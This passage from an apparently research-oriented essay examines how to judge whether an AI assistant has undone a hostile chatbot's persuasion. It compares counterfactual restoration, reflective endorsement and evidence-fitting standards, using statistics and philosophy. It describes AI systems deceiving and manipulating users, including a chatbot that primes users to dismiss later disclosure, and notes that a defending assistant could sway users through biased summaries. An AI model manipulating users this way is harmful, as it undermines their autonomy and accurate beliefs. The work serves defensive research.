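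Larger studies have the same problem to a lesser degree. In one version of the *Just the Facts* experiment, the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The AI's effect was 1.8 points smaller than in the standard version, but the difference was not significant, and the plausible range ran from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger. Since the standard effect was only 10.9 points, the announcement might have removed more than half of it or none of it. Costello and colleagues note that each of these comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points.

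An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the attack has been undone. Before collecting any data, researchers choose a margin, δ, below which a residue would be too small to matter. They then have to reject both the possibility that the true residue is δ or more in the attacker's direction and the possibility that it is δ or more in the opposite direction. They do this by calculating a 90 per cent confidence interval for *R* and checking that all of it lies between −δ and +δ. A small study fails this test because its interval is too wide.

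If the true residue is zero, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2σ²(1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation. The figure 1.645 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of wrongly declaring equivalence, and 1.282 to an 80 per cent chance of correctly declaring it. Smith and colleagues planned their study around a standard deviation of about 22. With that value and a margin of 3 points, the formula gives about 920 people per group.

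That is a minimum because it assumes the defence is perfect. If the defence leaves a residue of 1 point, the same test needs about 1,500 people per group. DISARM had about 240 per group. If Smith and colleagues had added an unattacked group of the same size, the interval would have extended about 3.3 points either side of the estimate, so even an estimated residue of zero would not have shown equivalence within 3 points.

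### Choosing the margin

Halving the margin quadruples the number of people required:

| Margin | People per group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 330 |
| 3 points | 920 |
| 2 points | 2,070 |
| 1 point | 8,290 |

It is better to base the margin on the smallest leftover shift in belief that would do real harm than on what the budget allows. That threshold depends on how many people the attacker can reach. A leftover shift of 3 points will rarely change one person's choice of savings account, but the same shift across an electorate might change the result of an election.

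The stealth experiment on universal basic income gives a sense of scale. A margin of 3 points with a standard deviation of 22 is 0.14 standard deviations, about four times the effect of the whole eight-week campaign. An equivalence test with that margin could have declared the campaign neutralised with no defence at all. Yet Velez and colleagues say that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election. A margin that small would require nearly 15,000 people per group. (Attitudes to a policy are not the same as credence in a claim, so the comparison is rough.)

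The margin must also be small relative to the attack. If an attack adds only 4 points, a defence could leave nearly three-quarters of that effect in place and still pass with a margin of 3. Researchers should therefore first show that the attack has a substantial effect on people without the defence. In the same stealth experiment, one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, ten times as much as the eight-week campaign. An attack that strong would be a fair test with a margin of 0.14, but the stealth campaign would not, because its effect was smaller than that margin even without a defence.

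Researchers can also report the smallest margin their data would support, so that readers can compare it with the margin they would accept. Costello and colleagues do this in the first study of their paper on promoting conspiracies. The AI arguing for a theory and the AI arguing against it moved people by similar amounts, with an estimated difference of 1.5 points and a 95 per cent interval from −1.0 to 4.0. Taking the larger end of the interval as the bound, they can conclude that the two effects were equivalent to within about 4 points, but not to within 3.

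### Telling the last speaker what it wants to hear

All of these calculations use what people report, which may differ from what they believe. Participants often guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and some will give it, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. This is a particular worry here because the defence often comes last. If the attack's remaining effect is 5 points, and people lower their ratings by 5 points to please the assistant that has just corrected them, the measured effect will be zero.

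The *Just the Facts* experiments suggest that demand effects are modest. In one condition, the AI told participants that their theory was false and tried to persuade them without using evidence or reasoned argument. The expected answer was just as obvious in this condition, yet credence fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 when the AI could use facts. If the wish to please was equally strong in both conditions, it explains at most about 3.8 points of the larger fall. Telling people outright that the AI was trying to change their minds did not increase the effect, although an account based on politeness might predict that it would.

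A distortion of 3.8 points is small compared with an effect of 10.9 points, but it is larger than a 3-point margin, so it could determine the result of an equivalence test.

The paper on promoting conspiracies offers another argument against demand effects. In its fourth study, participants also wrote mock social media posts and said how likely they were to share them. AIs arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it considerably, but raised willingness to post in its favour much less. Costello and colleagues reason that people who were only trying to please would have shifted on both measures. This is suggestive at best, because moving a slider is easy, whereas people may hesitate to attach their name to a conspiracy theory even in a hypothetical post.

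Researchers can reduce the problem by ending every group's session with a neutral conversation, so that the defence no longer comes last. Velez and colleagues used a similar conversation, about participants' impressions of autumn, as a control at the end of their study. Researchers could also collect the final rating in a separate survey that never mentions the AI, repeat it some days later, or have people stake money on the claim. The group that receives the defence without an attack provides a partial check. If a warning lowers ratings in that group too, some of the apparent recovery among attacked users may be politeness or general caution.

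### The analogy with restitution

The case for this standard is that the defence removes an influence that should not have been there and adds none of its own. The assistant does not need to decide who should win an election or whether a tax is fair. The standard also limits how far the assistant's maker can sway users. Suppose an attack raises a voter's support for a candidate from 40 to 55, and the defence lowers it to 20. The attack has failed, but if the voter would otherwise have stayed at 40, the defence has left them further from that belief than the attack did.

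Lawyers have a similar idea in restitution, which means restoring what a wrongful act has taken away. In the 1928 Chorzów Factory case, about a German-owned factory that Poland had taken over, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation must "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". *Revisiting the Chorzów Factory Standard of Reparation* recounts that the court wanted to re-establish the situation that would in all probability have existed without the act, which is the legal equivalent of the belief the user would have held without the attack.

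The lawyers who later wrote this into general rules divided the task between restitution and compensation. In a draft commentary, the International Law Commission (1993), a United Nations body of legal experts, noted that some writers define restitution as a return to the situation before the wrong, and others as a return to the situation that would have existed without it. The commission chose the first definition because the earlier situation can be clearly determined without a "theoretical reconstruction" of what might have been. Compensation could then cover the rest, such as profits the owner would have made in the meantime. The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) kept this definition.

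For beliefs, the argument favours restoring what the user would have believed without the attack, rather than what they believed before it. If a defence returns someone to an out-of-date opinion, a cash payment can't supply the news they missed, so no second remedy can make up the difference. And a control group provides, at least on average, the theoretical reconstruction that the commission wanted to avoid.

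The legal rule also excuses states from restitution when the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. Similarly, an assistant should not badger a user for an hour to remove the last 2 points of an attack's effect. The commission treated restitution as something the injured state may claim or give up in favour of compensation, and a user might likewise prefer to keep a belief that an attack gave them. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because in law the wrongdoer repairs the damage, whereas here the assistant does, as a third party with opinions and commercial interests of its own. This is a further reason to hold it to a narrow task.

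### Objections to restoring the counterfactual belief

One objection is that the earlier belief may have been false, and it seems perverse to call a defence successful for restoring a false belief. The participant who started at 49 on chemtrails would probably have stayed near there without the experiment, and 49 is far too high. Such mistakes were typical of the conspiracy studies, where an automated fact-checker judged 91 per cent of participants' theories to be false.

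The reply is that undoing an attack and educating the user are separate jobs. The assistant may do both, but it should be open about educating the user, and researchers should not credit the resulting extra change in belief to the defence. This is convincing for disputed political questions, where users have good reason not to want their assistant improving their opinions uninvited. It is less convincing for matters of fact, where the two jobs are hard to separate in practice. Explaining that the trails behind aircraft are condensed water rebuts the attacker's false evidence, but it also gives the user a reason to go below 49. To return the user to exactly 49, the assistant would have to withhold part of a good explanation.

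When the claim is plainly false and the defence has used accurate evidence, it makes sense to treat the two directions differently. A remaining shift toward the attacker's claim is still a failure, while overshoot, a shift past the belief the user would have held without the attack, is something to report and explain. Researchers who do this need to test only whether the remaining shift toward the attacker's claim is below the margin, which takes about 665 people per group instead of the 920 needed to test both directions. They should still publish the overshoot, because a pushy assistant can produce as much of it as a well-informed one.

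Another difficulty is that attacks often contain true information. An AI selling a bad fund may correctly tell a user that their current fund charges high fees. The user would not have known this without the attack, so fully restoring the belief they would otherwise have held would require them to disregard a fact. In the first three conspiracy experiments, most of what the AI said in favour of the theories was accurate. Even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, the AI raised credence in the theories by 10.7 points in the first study and 11.5 in the second.

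Researchers can meet this objection by asking what the user would believe after learning the same true facts from an honest source, rather than what the user would believe if the conversation had never happened. The unattacked group would read a neutral summary of those facts, much as one group in the Trump study read a list of what was known. The defence would then have to remove the effect of the deception while leaving the effect of the information. Some evidence suggests this is possible. In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues found that a conversation *against* a conspiracy theory kept its effect after a correction, so corrections do not always erase the effect of what came before them.

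But an attacker can mislead with true facts by leaving out their context, so an honest summary has to restore that context. Someone must decide which context is relevant, so the standard can no longer be described as adding nothing.

The last objection is that another persuader might have produced the same belief. Suppose a chatbot convinces a user of an invented scandal on Tuesday, and a second chatbot would otherwise have convinced them of it on Wednesday. By Thursday, the user's belief is the same as it would have been without the first attack, so the residue is zero and a defence apparently has nothing to undo.

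If another persuader would have led the user to the same belief without the attack, the right response depends on who that persuader is. If it is another attacker, the comparison should leave out both attacks, because the second deception would not excuse the first. If it is a friend with good arguments, the user would have reached the belief honestly, so an assistant has no reason to remove it, although the hostile chatbot still wronged the user by deceiving them.

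This goal is easier to state than to measure. A control group is exposed to whatever propaganda is already circulating, so an experiment measures only the effect of one more attack. If a campaign reached nearly everyone through many chatbots at once, the control group would have absorbed it too. Both *A* and *R* could then be close to zero even though the whole population believed the attacker's story.

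## A belief the user would endorse on reflection

Even if researchers knew exactly what a user would have believed without an attack, the user might not want that belief back. It might be false, or come from propaganda that was already circulating. Under another standard, a defence succeeds if the user ends up with a belief they would approve of if they had enough information, thought it through, and knew how they came to hold it. This approval is called *reflective endorsement*.

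Suppose again that the correction lowered the chemtrails rating to 10 for the participant who had gone from 49 to 99. Someone then explains what each AI was doing and which claims were false. The participant might answer that they no longer have evidence for the theory, so 10 is about right. Or they might feel that two AIs have pressured them for half an hour, and prefer to say 40 until they have read something for themselves. The rating of 10 passes if they give the first answer but not the second.

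### What the user endorses, and under what conditions

A user can approve of a belief without approving of how they got it. The investor who learnt about their fund's high fees from a dishonest AI may resent the AI's methods but keep the belief, because the fund's website confirms it. If the standard also required approval of the methods, it would exclude true beliefs that users learnt from an attacker in ways they resent. The standard therefore applies only to the belief, but the user must know about the methods when they judge it.

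It also matters who does the endorsing. Researchers can easily ask the user straight after the defence, but the user may still believe some of the attacker's lies. The approval that counts is that of a better-informed version of the user, which researchers have to estimate by informing real people. At a minimum, those people should learn:

- what each AI said, and which claims were false
- what the attacker wanted
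- what the assistant did, and which company makes it
- the best evidence on each side that a diligent person could find.

They also need time to think without either AI prompting them.

Few people could say whether they endorse a credence of 60 rather than 57, so it is better to ask users for a range. The belief passes if the rating the user gave after the defence falls inside the range they give after reflection. Researchers should report how wide the ranges are, since any belief would pass if the range were 0 to 100.

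### The philosophical sources

The idea began as an account of desires. In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. As Pomona College's course notes on the paper explain, Frankfurt gave most weight to *second-order volitions*, in which a person wants a particular desire to move them to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but does not want that craving to move them, so they can say that a force other than their own makes them take it. A willing addict is just as dependent but is happy to have the craving, and in Frankfurt's view takes the drug freely.

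Frankfurt considered only how a person's attitudes fit together now. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, also considered how the person acquired them. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's conditions for being autonomous, or self-governing, with respect to a desire. The first is that the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. This lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection. The person's self-reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

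Suppose a chatbot flatters a user into supporting a policy while hiding its purpose. If the user is pleased with their new opinion, they have the kind of approval Frankfurt described. But they probably fail Christman's test, because they would have resisted if they had seen what the chatbot was doing.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton introduced the better-informed self to explain what is good for a person. A+ is a person, A, given complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their circumstances and a faultless ability to work out how to achieve their ends. What is good for A is roughly what A+ would want A to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make this worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead.

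### From desires to beliefs

Christman left open whether the model works for beliefs. It needs several changes.

Railton's A+ knows too much to set the standard for a user's beliefs. If A+ knows whether a politician took a bribe, A+ could only recommend a credence of 0 or 100. A user who had sensibly settled on 30 after reading everything published would then fail, and the standard would only test whether the user is right. Railton sketched a parallel for beliefs that avoids this problem by using a random process. Someone who knew all the relevant physics might still give a one-in-five chance that a uranium sample will decay at a certain rate. Bribery isn't random in this way, so "adequate information" has to mean the evidence a diligent user could get.

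Endorsing a belief must also mean judging that the evidence supports it. A patient who knows that recovery is unlikely may still be glad to believe they will recover, but they don't endorse that belief in this sense.

People who decide that a belief has no support usually stop holding it, so few believers are like the unwilling addict, who has a craving he rejects. Hostile AI persuasion may produce some exceptions. For example, a user may accept that an AI invented a scandal and still trust the candidate slightly less than before. This suspicion resembles the addict's craving, and asking whether the user endorses it could expose it where a single rating would not.

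A well-known objection from the philosopher David Enoch has less force for beliefs than for desires. Enoch asks why people who think desires make things good should prefer informed desires to uninformed ones. In a passage quoted in a discussion of gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a post about full-information accounts, he compares informed desires to a watch with a charged battery. Charging the battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and nobody would need to charge the battery.

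A factual belief, such as that a politician took a bribe, is true or false whatever anyone thinks, so the user's endorsement on reflection is only evidence that the belief is right. Endorsement carries more weight on questions of value, such as whether lower taxes are worth poorer services, because there may be no right answer beyond the user's considered view.

### The argument for the standard

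The case for judging a defence this way has four steps:

1. The assistant works for the user, so the user's own standards should decide which beliefs are acceptable.
2. An attack can leave the user with a belief that violates those standards, because the user does not know which claims were false or why the attacker made them.
3. When users have adequate information and time, their verdict expresses their standards better than the rating they gave straight after the defence.
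4. So a defence has succeeded if it leaves the user with a belief that would survive such reflection.

The first premise is persuasive for beliefs about politics and religion, but less so when a belief endangers someone else, such as a child whose parent now rejects vaccines. The second is hard to dispute. Most of the disagreement is about the third. Philosophers have doubted that reflection expresses a person's own standards when someone has tampered with them, that it improves beliefs at all, and that it leads to a single conclusion.

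### When the attack also produces the endorsement

Mele imagined a woman, Beth, whom manipulators secretly turn into a psychological duplicate of the cult leader Charles Manson. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert, 2009) discusses the case at length. The new Beth would presumably approve of her new values, because she would judge them by those same values.

Over several months, a chatbot might first persuade a user that journalists and scientists lie for money, and only later tell them that an election was rigged. When the user's assistant reveals what the chatbot was doing, the user replies that this is exactly what the liars would say. The belief survives full disclosure because the chatbot prepared the user to dismiss it.

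Robert Young held that a desire is a person's own if they still identify with it after learning where it came from. Christman objected that strong enough conditioning could produce that identification too. Requiring the belief to fit the rest of the person's outlook doesn't solve this problem, since a manipulator could shape the person's whole life consistently.

Frankfurt accepted that a person's history makes no difference, and held that even a thoroughly manipulated person is responsible for acting on desires they endorse. Talbert reaches a similar conclusion about Beth for a different reason. If she maliciously injures someone, her ill will is real, and it is reasonable to blame her for it. This may well be right about blame, but it does not help to assess a defence. If a chatbot turns a user into a fanatic who harasses a neighbour, the user may deserve blame, but the chatbot has still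 wronged the user.

Everybody's standards come from somewhere, including parents, schools and friends, so a defence can't be expected to find a self that nobody has influenced. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* describes a dispute over why manipulated people seem unfree. One side points to their lack of ultimate control over their actions, and the other to the damage manipulation does to their psychological capacities. Of the two, only the damaged capacities are something an assistant could repair. That is also a reason to check whether the user still responds to good reasons, as well as whether they approve of their belief.

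To look for manufactured endorsement, researchers can randomly assign people either to an attack followed by a defence or to neither, then have everyone complete the same reflection. Suppose the unattacked group settles on an average rating of 40 and the attacked group on 55. Members of both groups approve of their own ratings, but the attack has changed the average rating they endorse by 15 points. This comparison can't identify which people were affected.

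In the conspiracy experiments, one conversation raised both trust in AI and belief in other conspiracies. Either change could affect how a person reflects later, even though a ten-message conversation probably can't remake anyone's standards of evidence.

### Whether reflection improves beliefs

Hilary Kornblith argues in *Epistemic Justification and Reflection* that people overrate reflection, which is sometimes reliable and sometimes not, like any other psychological process. People who reflect on badly formed beliefs may just build a "protective bubble" around them. On this view, the purpose of reflecting is to reach the truth, and being satisfied with one's beliefs is not an achievement in itself.

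Kornblith relies partly on a 1977 report by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise* recounts that they were more than three times as likely to choose the pair on the far right as the one on the far left. Apparently none of them mentioned position as a reason, and most cited the look or texture of the fabric. Similarly, a user won over by a chatbot's flattery may sincerely say that the laboratory findings convinced them.

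The reviewer questions how much this proves. Other studies have not always found a preference for the rightmost item, and choosing between identical stockings is a strange task. People may also have better insight into decisions they have consciously reasoned through. The reviewer points to research, which Kornblith does not discuss, on conditions in which self-consciousness makes people more accurate. However, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2015 that philosophers kept making biased judgments despite their training and reflection.

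Ambardekar (2024), in *On the Epistemic Value of Reflection*, replies that Kornblith's evidence concerns people reflecting alone. When people reason together, someone who disagrees can challenge a weak reason that the person relying on it would have let pass. Ambardekar claims to show only that Kornblith's evidence does not count against joint reflection, not that joint reflection is reliable overall.

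Ambardekar also separates reasoning about one's own beliefs from reasoning about whether one claim supports another. To answer "Why do you believe this?", users must know what caused their belief, which is what the shoppers got wrong. They can answer "Does this air sample support the theory?" without reconstructing how the attack worked on them, though they may still weigh the sample badly. Researchers should therefore test users mostly with the second kind of question, and tell them what caused their belief instead of expecting them to find out by introspection.

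### Re-rating after disclosure

The most direct measurement is to tell users everything about the attack and then ask them to rate the belief again. The DISARM experiment came close to this, and some of its participants still intended to follow advice from an AI they had learnt was manipulative.

If a user still holds a belief after learning the attacker's aim, the belief does not depend on ignorance of that aim, but it may still rest on poor evidence. A user may also drop a true belief because of who told them, so researchers should include some claims that the attacker supported with accurate facts, such as one about a fund's fees. Ideally, users would drop only the beliefs that rest on fabricated evidence.

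Railton warned that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to change them, and the same is surely true of beliefs. This test therefore needs a control group that receives no disclosure and rates the claim again after the same interval.

An assistant could bias this test by how it describes the attack to the user. "An AI lied to you about this fund" and "an AI that earns commission gave you two true figures and one false one" might describe the same conversation, but the first would probably lower the user's rating further. Someone other than the assistant's maker should write this disclosure, and it should also cover the assistant's part in changing the user's mind.

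### Several routes to an answer

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that appealing to fully informed preferences is unworkable. Connie Rosati published a related criticism a year later. According to Shemmer's (2011) summary in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, both argue that a person fully informed about possible lives would have to know how each feels from the inside, which is impossible because nobody can occupy conflicting points of view at once.

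Taking the lives one at a time does not solve the problem. Someone who remembered the earlier lives would not experience the later ones as an ordinary person would, and someone who forgot each life before starting the next might judge the lives differently each time.

This is less of a problem for factual beliefs, because a person can assess a soil sample without having lived as a conspiracy theorist. But the order in which people learn things may still affect what they end up believing. Railton suggested working out what A+ would want by imagining a long series of small changes in belief. He conceded that this works only if their order makes no difference in the end, which he called a big "if".

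Suppose a user's credence that a company hid a safety fault is 45%. This means odds of about 0.82, which is the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. There are two equally strong arguments, one for the claim and one against. The argument for it should multiply the odds by 3.5, and the argument against should divide them by 3.5. These changes cancel out, so a perfect reasoner would finish at 45% whichever argument came first.

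Suppose this user gives full weight to the argument they read first and only half weight to the second, so that the second changes the odds by the square root of 3.5, or about 1.87. The results are then:

| Order | Final odds | Final credence |
|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.82 × 3.5 ÷ 1.87 = 1.53 | 60 |
| Against, then for | 0.82 ÷ 3.5 × 1.87 = 0.44 | 30 |

In both cases, the user has read the same two arguments, thought about them and approved of the result. (No real person could take both routes with a fresh mind, so imagine wiping the user's memory in between.)

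If 30 and 60 both count as endorsed, along with every rating between them, an attack that moved this user from 35 to 55 would leave nothing to repair. But there is no good reason to choose between 30 and 60 when the order of reading is the only reason they differ. In a similar case from Shemmer, a person's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require, and the actual person would have no good reason to convert too.

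The average of the two ratings is 45, which is correct only because the arguments are equally strong. If the argument for the claim multiplied the odds by 9 and the argument against halved them, the two orders would give ratings of 84 and 55, which average about 70. A perfect reasoner would finish at 79.

This user has no settled view, only a range from 30 to 60. One commenter on *Against utilitarianism* makes a similar point about lives, arguing that if some informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better. With beliefs, we can also show the user both results and let them reread the arguments. If they then settle near 45 regardless of which order they started with, they do have a view they can endorse.

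In a *convergence test*, researchers would randomly assign users to different routes, such as different orders or sources, and compare their final ratings. The average ratings should pass an equivalence test, which requires at least 920 people per route with a margin of 3 points and the assumptions used earlier.

Even then, order effects could cancel out across users. If half the users give more weight to the first argument and half to the last, each route will produce the same mixture of 30s and 60s. To detect this, researchers would have to test each person on several similar claims, varying the order of the arguments, and see whether the same people keep favouring the argument they read first.

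If people converge on the same answer, it does not depend on which of the tested routes they took, but it may still be wrong. An assistant that chooses the arguments can easily produce convergence. If it leaves out the best argument for a claim, users may end up doubting the claim whatever order they read the rest in. Some of the routes should therefore use material from people who disagree with the assistant, or from a rival company's assistant.

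### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed *deliberative polling* to find out what the public would think about an issue given a good chance to consider it. Organisers survey a random sample and give them briefing material that advocates on different sides have checked. The participants then discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators, question experts who disagree with one another, and take the survey again. This is the kind of joint reflection that Ambardekar defends.

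Researchers could test a defence by putting everyone through the attack and the defence, then randomly assigning half of them to deliberate. If the two halves finish with equivalent average ratings, the defence had already moved the average to about where deliberation would have. That result would be evidence of what such users would think on average after hearing objections from other people, but an assistant couldn't use it to determine what a particular user would endorse.

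During deliberation, people who remember the attacker's false claims may repeat them to their group, and a confident speaker may win the others over without good reasons. Group members also influence one another, so 300 people in 20 groups provide less evidence than 300 people answering separately.

Balance is harder to define for facts than for values. A panel on tax policy can reasonably include equal numbers from each side, but doing the same for chemtrails would give participants a false picture of the evidence. Someone therefore has to decide how much time each side deserves.

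An assistant that wrote the briefing or moderated the discussion could strongly influence the result. It could call on the most persuasive critic of a claim and the least articulate supporter, or summarise one side's case more generously. Organisers can limit this by having both sides approve the briefing and by publishing the transcripts. They could also randomly assign some groups to a human moderator and check whether their results differ.

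### Standards the user sets in advance

Users can also decide beforehand what would count as a good reason to change their minds. For example, a user might tell their assistant that they won't change their vote over a scandal unless two news organisations they already trust have reported it independently. Another might resolve never to move savings into a fund on the day they first hear of it. After an attack, the assistant or a researcher checks whether the user's new belief or decision meets the rule.

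This is the most promising answer to the case of Beth, because the user wrote the rule before the attacker could influence it. It also gives researchers a way to measure whether the person would have resisted if they had seen what was happening, which is Christman's question. Before an experiment, participants could read short descriptions of ways to influence someone, such as an adviser who hides a commission or a friend who keeps nagging, and say which they would accept. Researchers could later compare those answers with the methods the attacker used.

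A belief that passes this test meets the criteria the user held before the attack, but those criteria may be poor. Someone who trusts a single unreliable website can write a rule that accepts everything the site publishes. An attacker who knows the user's criteria can also try to satisfy them, for instance by creating a second fake source if the user requires two.

Rules can go out of date too. If a user learns that one of their trusted news organisations has been inventing stories, they should be able to stop relying on it. But an attacker would want to persuade them of the same thing. One compromise is to let users change a rule only after waiting a week and talking to a friend they named when they wrote it.

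An assistant could corrupt these standards when it helps to write them. Many people would probably accept its suggested list of trusted sources, and its maker might have commercial agreements with some of those sources. The assistant could also interpret "independently" strictly for claims it disputes and loosely for its own. Users can guard against this by holding the assistant to the same rule. For example, someone who wants two independent reports before believing a scandal about a candidate would also want two before believing the assistant's account of who was behind the attack.

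## Confidence that fits the evidence

A user can think carefully, approve of a belief and still be wrong. On questions of fact, a defence could instead aim to bring the user's confidence in line with the evidence, whatever they believed before the attack and however they feel about the result. By that standard, the participant whose belief in chemtrails went from 49 to 99 to 10 ended up closer to the right level of confidence than they started.

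"Fitting the evidence" can refer to calibration, accuracy or proportion, and a belief can have one of these without the others. Suppose a doctor knows that 90% of patients with a certain rash have a harmless allergy, and so is 90% confident that a new patient has one. The patient turns out to have something worse. The doctor's confidence was *proportionate*, because it matched the evidence, but it was not *accurate*, because it was far from the truth. The doctor is *calibrated* at that level if about 90% of the diagnoses made with 90% confidence are correct, in which case this patient is among the roughly 10% the doctor would be expected to get wrong.

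A single belief therefore can't show whether someone is calibrated. A calibrated person who rates a hundred claims at 99% will be wrong about one of them on average, and a belief in chemtrails could be that one. Even ten claims are too few, because if a calibrated person holds ten unrelated claims at 70%, anywhere from five to nine of them will be true about nine times in ten.

### Scoring a belief against the truth

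Accuracy is easier to measure if someone knows the answer. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced for weather forecasts. The score for one claim is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the credence, between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The score for several claims is the average of their individual scores. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst).

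The chemtrails theory is false, so the participant's three ratings score as follows:

- 49 before the attack: 0.49² = 0.24
- 99 after the attack: 0.99² = 0.98
- 10 after the correction: 0.10² = 0.01.

The last rating overshoots the counterfactual belief of 49 by 39 points. Under the Brier score, the same 39 points count as an improvement, and the score would be best if the participant went all the way to 0.

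Squaring the difference gives people a reason to report what they think. Someone who believes a claim is 70% likely and reports *r* expects a score of 0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*², which is lowest when *r* is 0.7. Statisticians call a rule with this property *proper*, and Yates notes that such rules are supposed to discourage hedging.

A good score on one claim can still be luck. In the conspiracy experiments, the correcting AI argued against every theory it was given, and the automated fact-checker rated only 2 per cent of the theories true. An AI with no information about the theories would have improved most people's scores just by lowering everyone's confidence in their theory.

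Researchers need a mixture of true and false claims to catch this. Suppose three users rate ten claims, five of which are true. One gives every claim 50%, one gives every claim 10%, and one gives the true claims 80% and the false ones 20%. Their Brier scores depend on two quantities. *Calibration error* is the squared gap between each level of confidence and the share of claims at that level that are true. *Resolution* reflects how well the user has separated likelier claims from less likely ones. For these ten claims, the Brier score equals the calibration error minus the resolution plus 0.25.

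| Answers | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10% throughout | 0.16 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 80% if true, 20% if false | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The user who answers 50% to everything is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't distinguish true claims from false ones. The user with the best score is slightly miscalibrated, because every claim they rate 80% likely is true and they should be more confident. A defence that aimed only at calibration could therefore succeed by teaching people to be unsure about everything.

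The 0.25 in that sum depends only on the mix of true and false claims, not on the user. For this reason, NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, advises against comparing Brier scores from different samples. If 9% of a set of claims were true, a user could answer 9% to every claim and score 0.08, which looks far better than 0.25 but takes no more insight. Groups being compared should rate the same claims.

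### Telling true from false, or doubting everything

*Discernment* is the ability to rate true claims higher than false ones. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate it from a general tendency to believe or doubt claims. The theory began in research on the senses, according to *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*. For example, someone who often reports hearing a faint tone may have good hearing, or may just tend to say "yes".

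Let *H* be the share of true claims a person accepts and *F* the share of false claims they accept. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d*′ means better discernment. A positive *c* means a lean towards answering "false", and a negative one a lean towards "true". Here is an invented user before and after two different defences:

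| | Accepts true claims | Accepts false claims | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| After a defence that teaches discernment | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
| After a defence that spreads doubt | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | +0.3 |

Both defences halve the number of falsehoods the user accepts, so they would score the same on a test that contains only false claims. Most tests of a correction are effectively of this kind.

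Many researchers subtract the average rating of false claims from the average rating of true ones. Higham warns that this difference can change when only the person's threshold for accepting claims has changed. Suppose a credulous user accepts 92 per cent of true claims and 62 per cent of false ones, a gap of 30 points. If that user becomes more doubtful about everything and accepts 80 and 40 per cent, the gap grows to 40 points, although *d*′ is still about 1.1. Higham recommends measures such as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the person rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Subtracting 20 points from every rating on a 0-to-100 scale doesn't change this area, unless some ratings hit the bottom of the scale.

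### Whether defences make people doubt true claims

There is good evidence that they can. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments run in 2022 with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two mock Facebook posts, which were fact-checks, tips on judging news, or news coverage about misinformation, depending on their group. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

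In the United States, fact-checks that named the politician or outlet responsible lowered ratings of false claims by 0.35 on the study's scale and ratings of true claims by 0.11. News coverage that warned about misinformation lowered ratings of false claims by 0.14 and of true claims by 0.13. Only the fact-checks improved discernment in the United States, and in Poland the news coverage reduced it. These discernment scores use the subtraction that Higham criticises. The effects in Hong Kong followed a similar pattern but were too small to distinguish from chance.

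Hoes and colleagues point out that most people see far more true news than false. The American fact-checks help only where more than about 23 per cent of what people read is false, and the alarmed coverage only where more than 47 per cent is. Both figures assume that a loss of belief in a true claim does as much harm as an equal loss of belief in a false claim does good. The same problem arose with the warden's false alarms about honest assistants.

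All the American effects had gone after a week, though, and seeing a couple of Facebook posts is very different from having an assistant rebut a particular lie. Later work is more reassuring about some defences. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. The experiments tested "inoculation", which uses games or short videos to show people manipulative techniques before they meet them. Both formats improved discrimination without making people generally more sceptical. A smaller reanalysis had found that two popular games made people answer "false" more often to everything and didn't improve discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes the new result, which rests on much more data, as a direct rebuttal.

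Some of the apparent scepticism may also come from test design. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, suggests that people may become more doubtful simply because a study shows them too many false items. A person who notices that most of the headlines are fake has good reason to distrust the next one.

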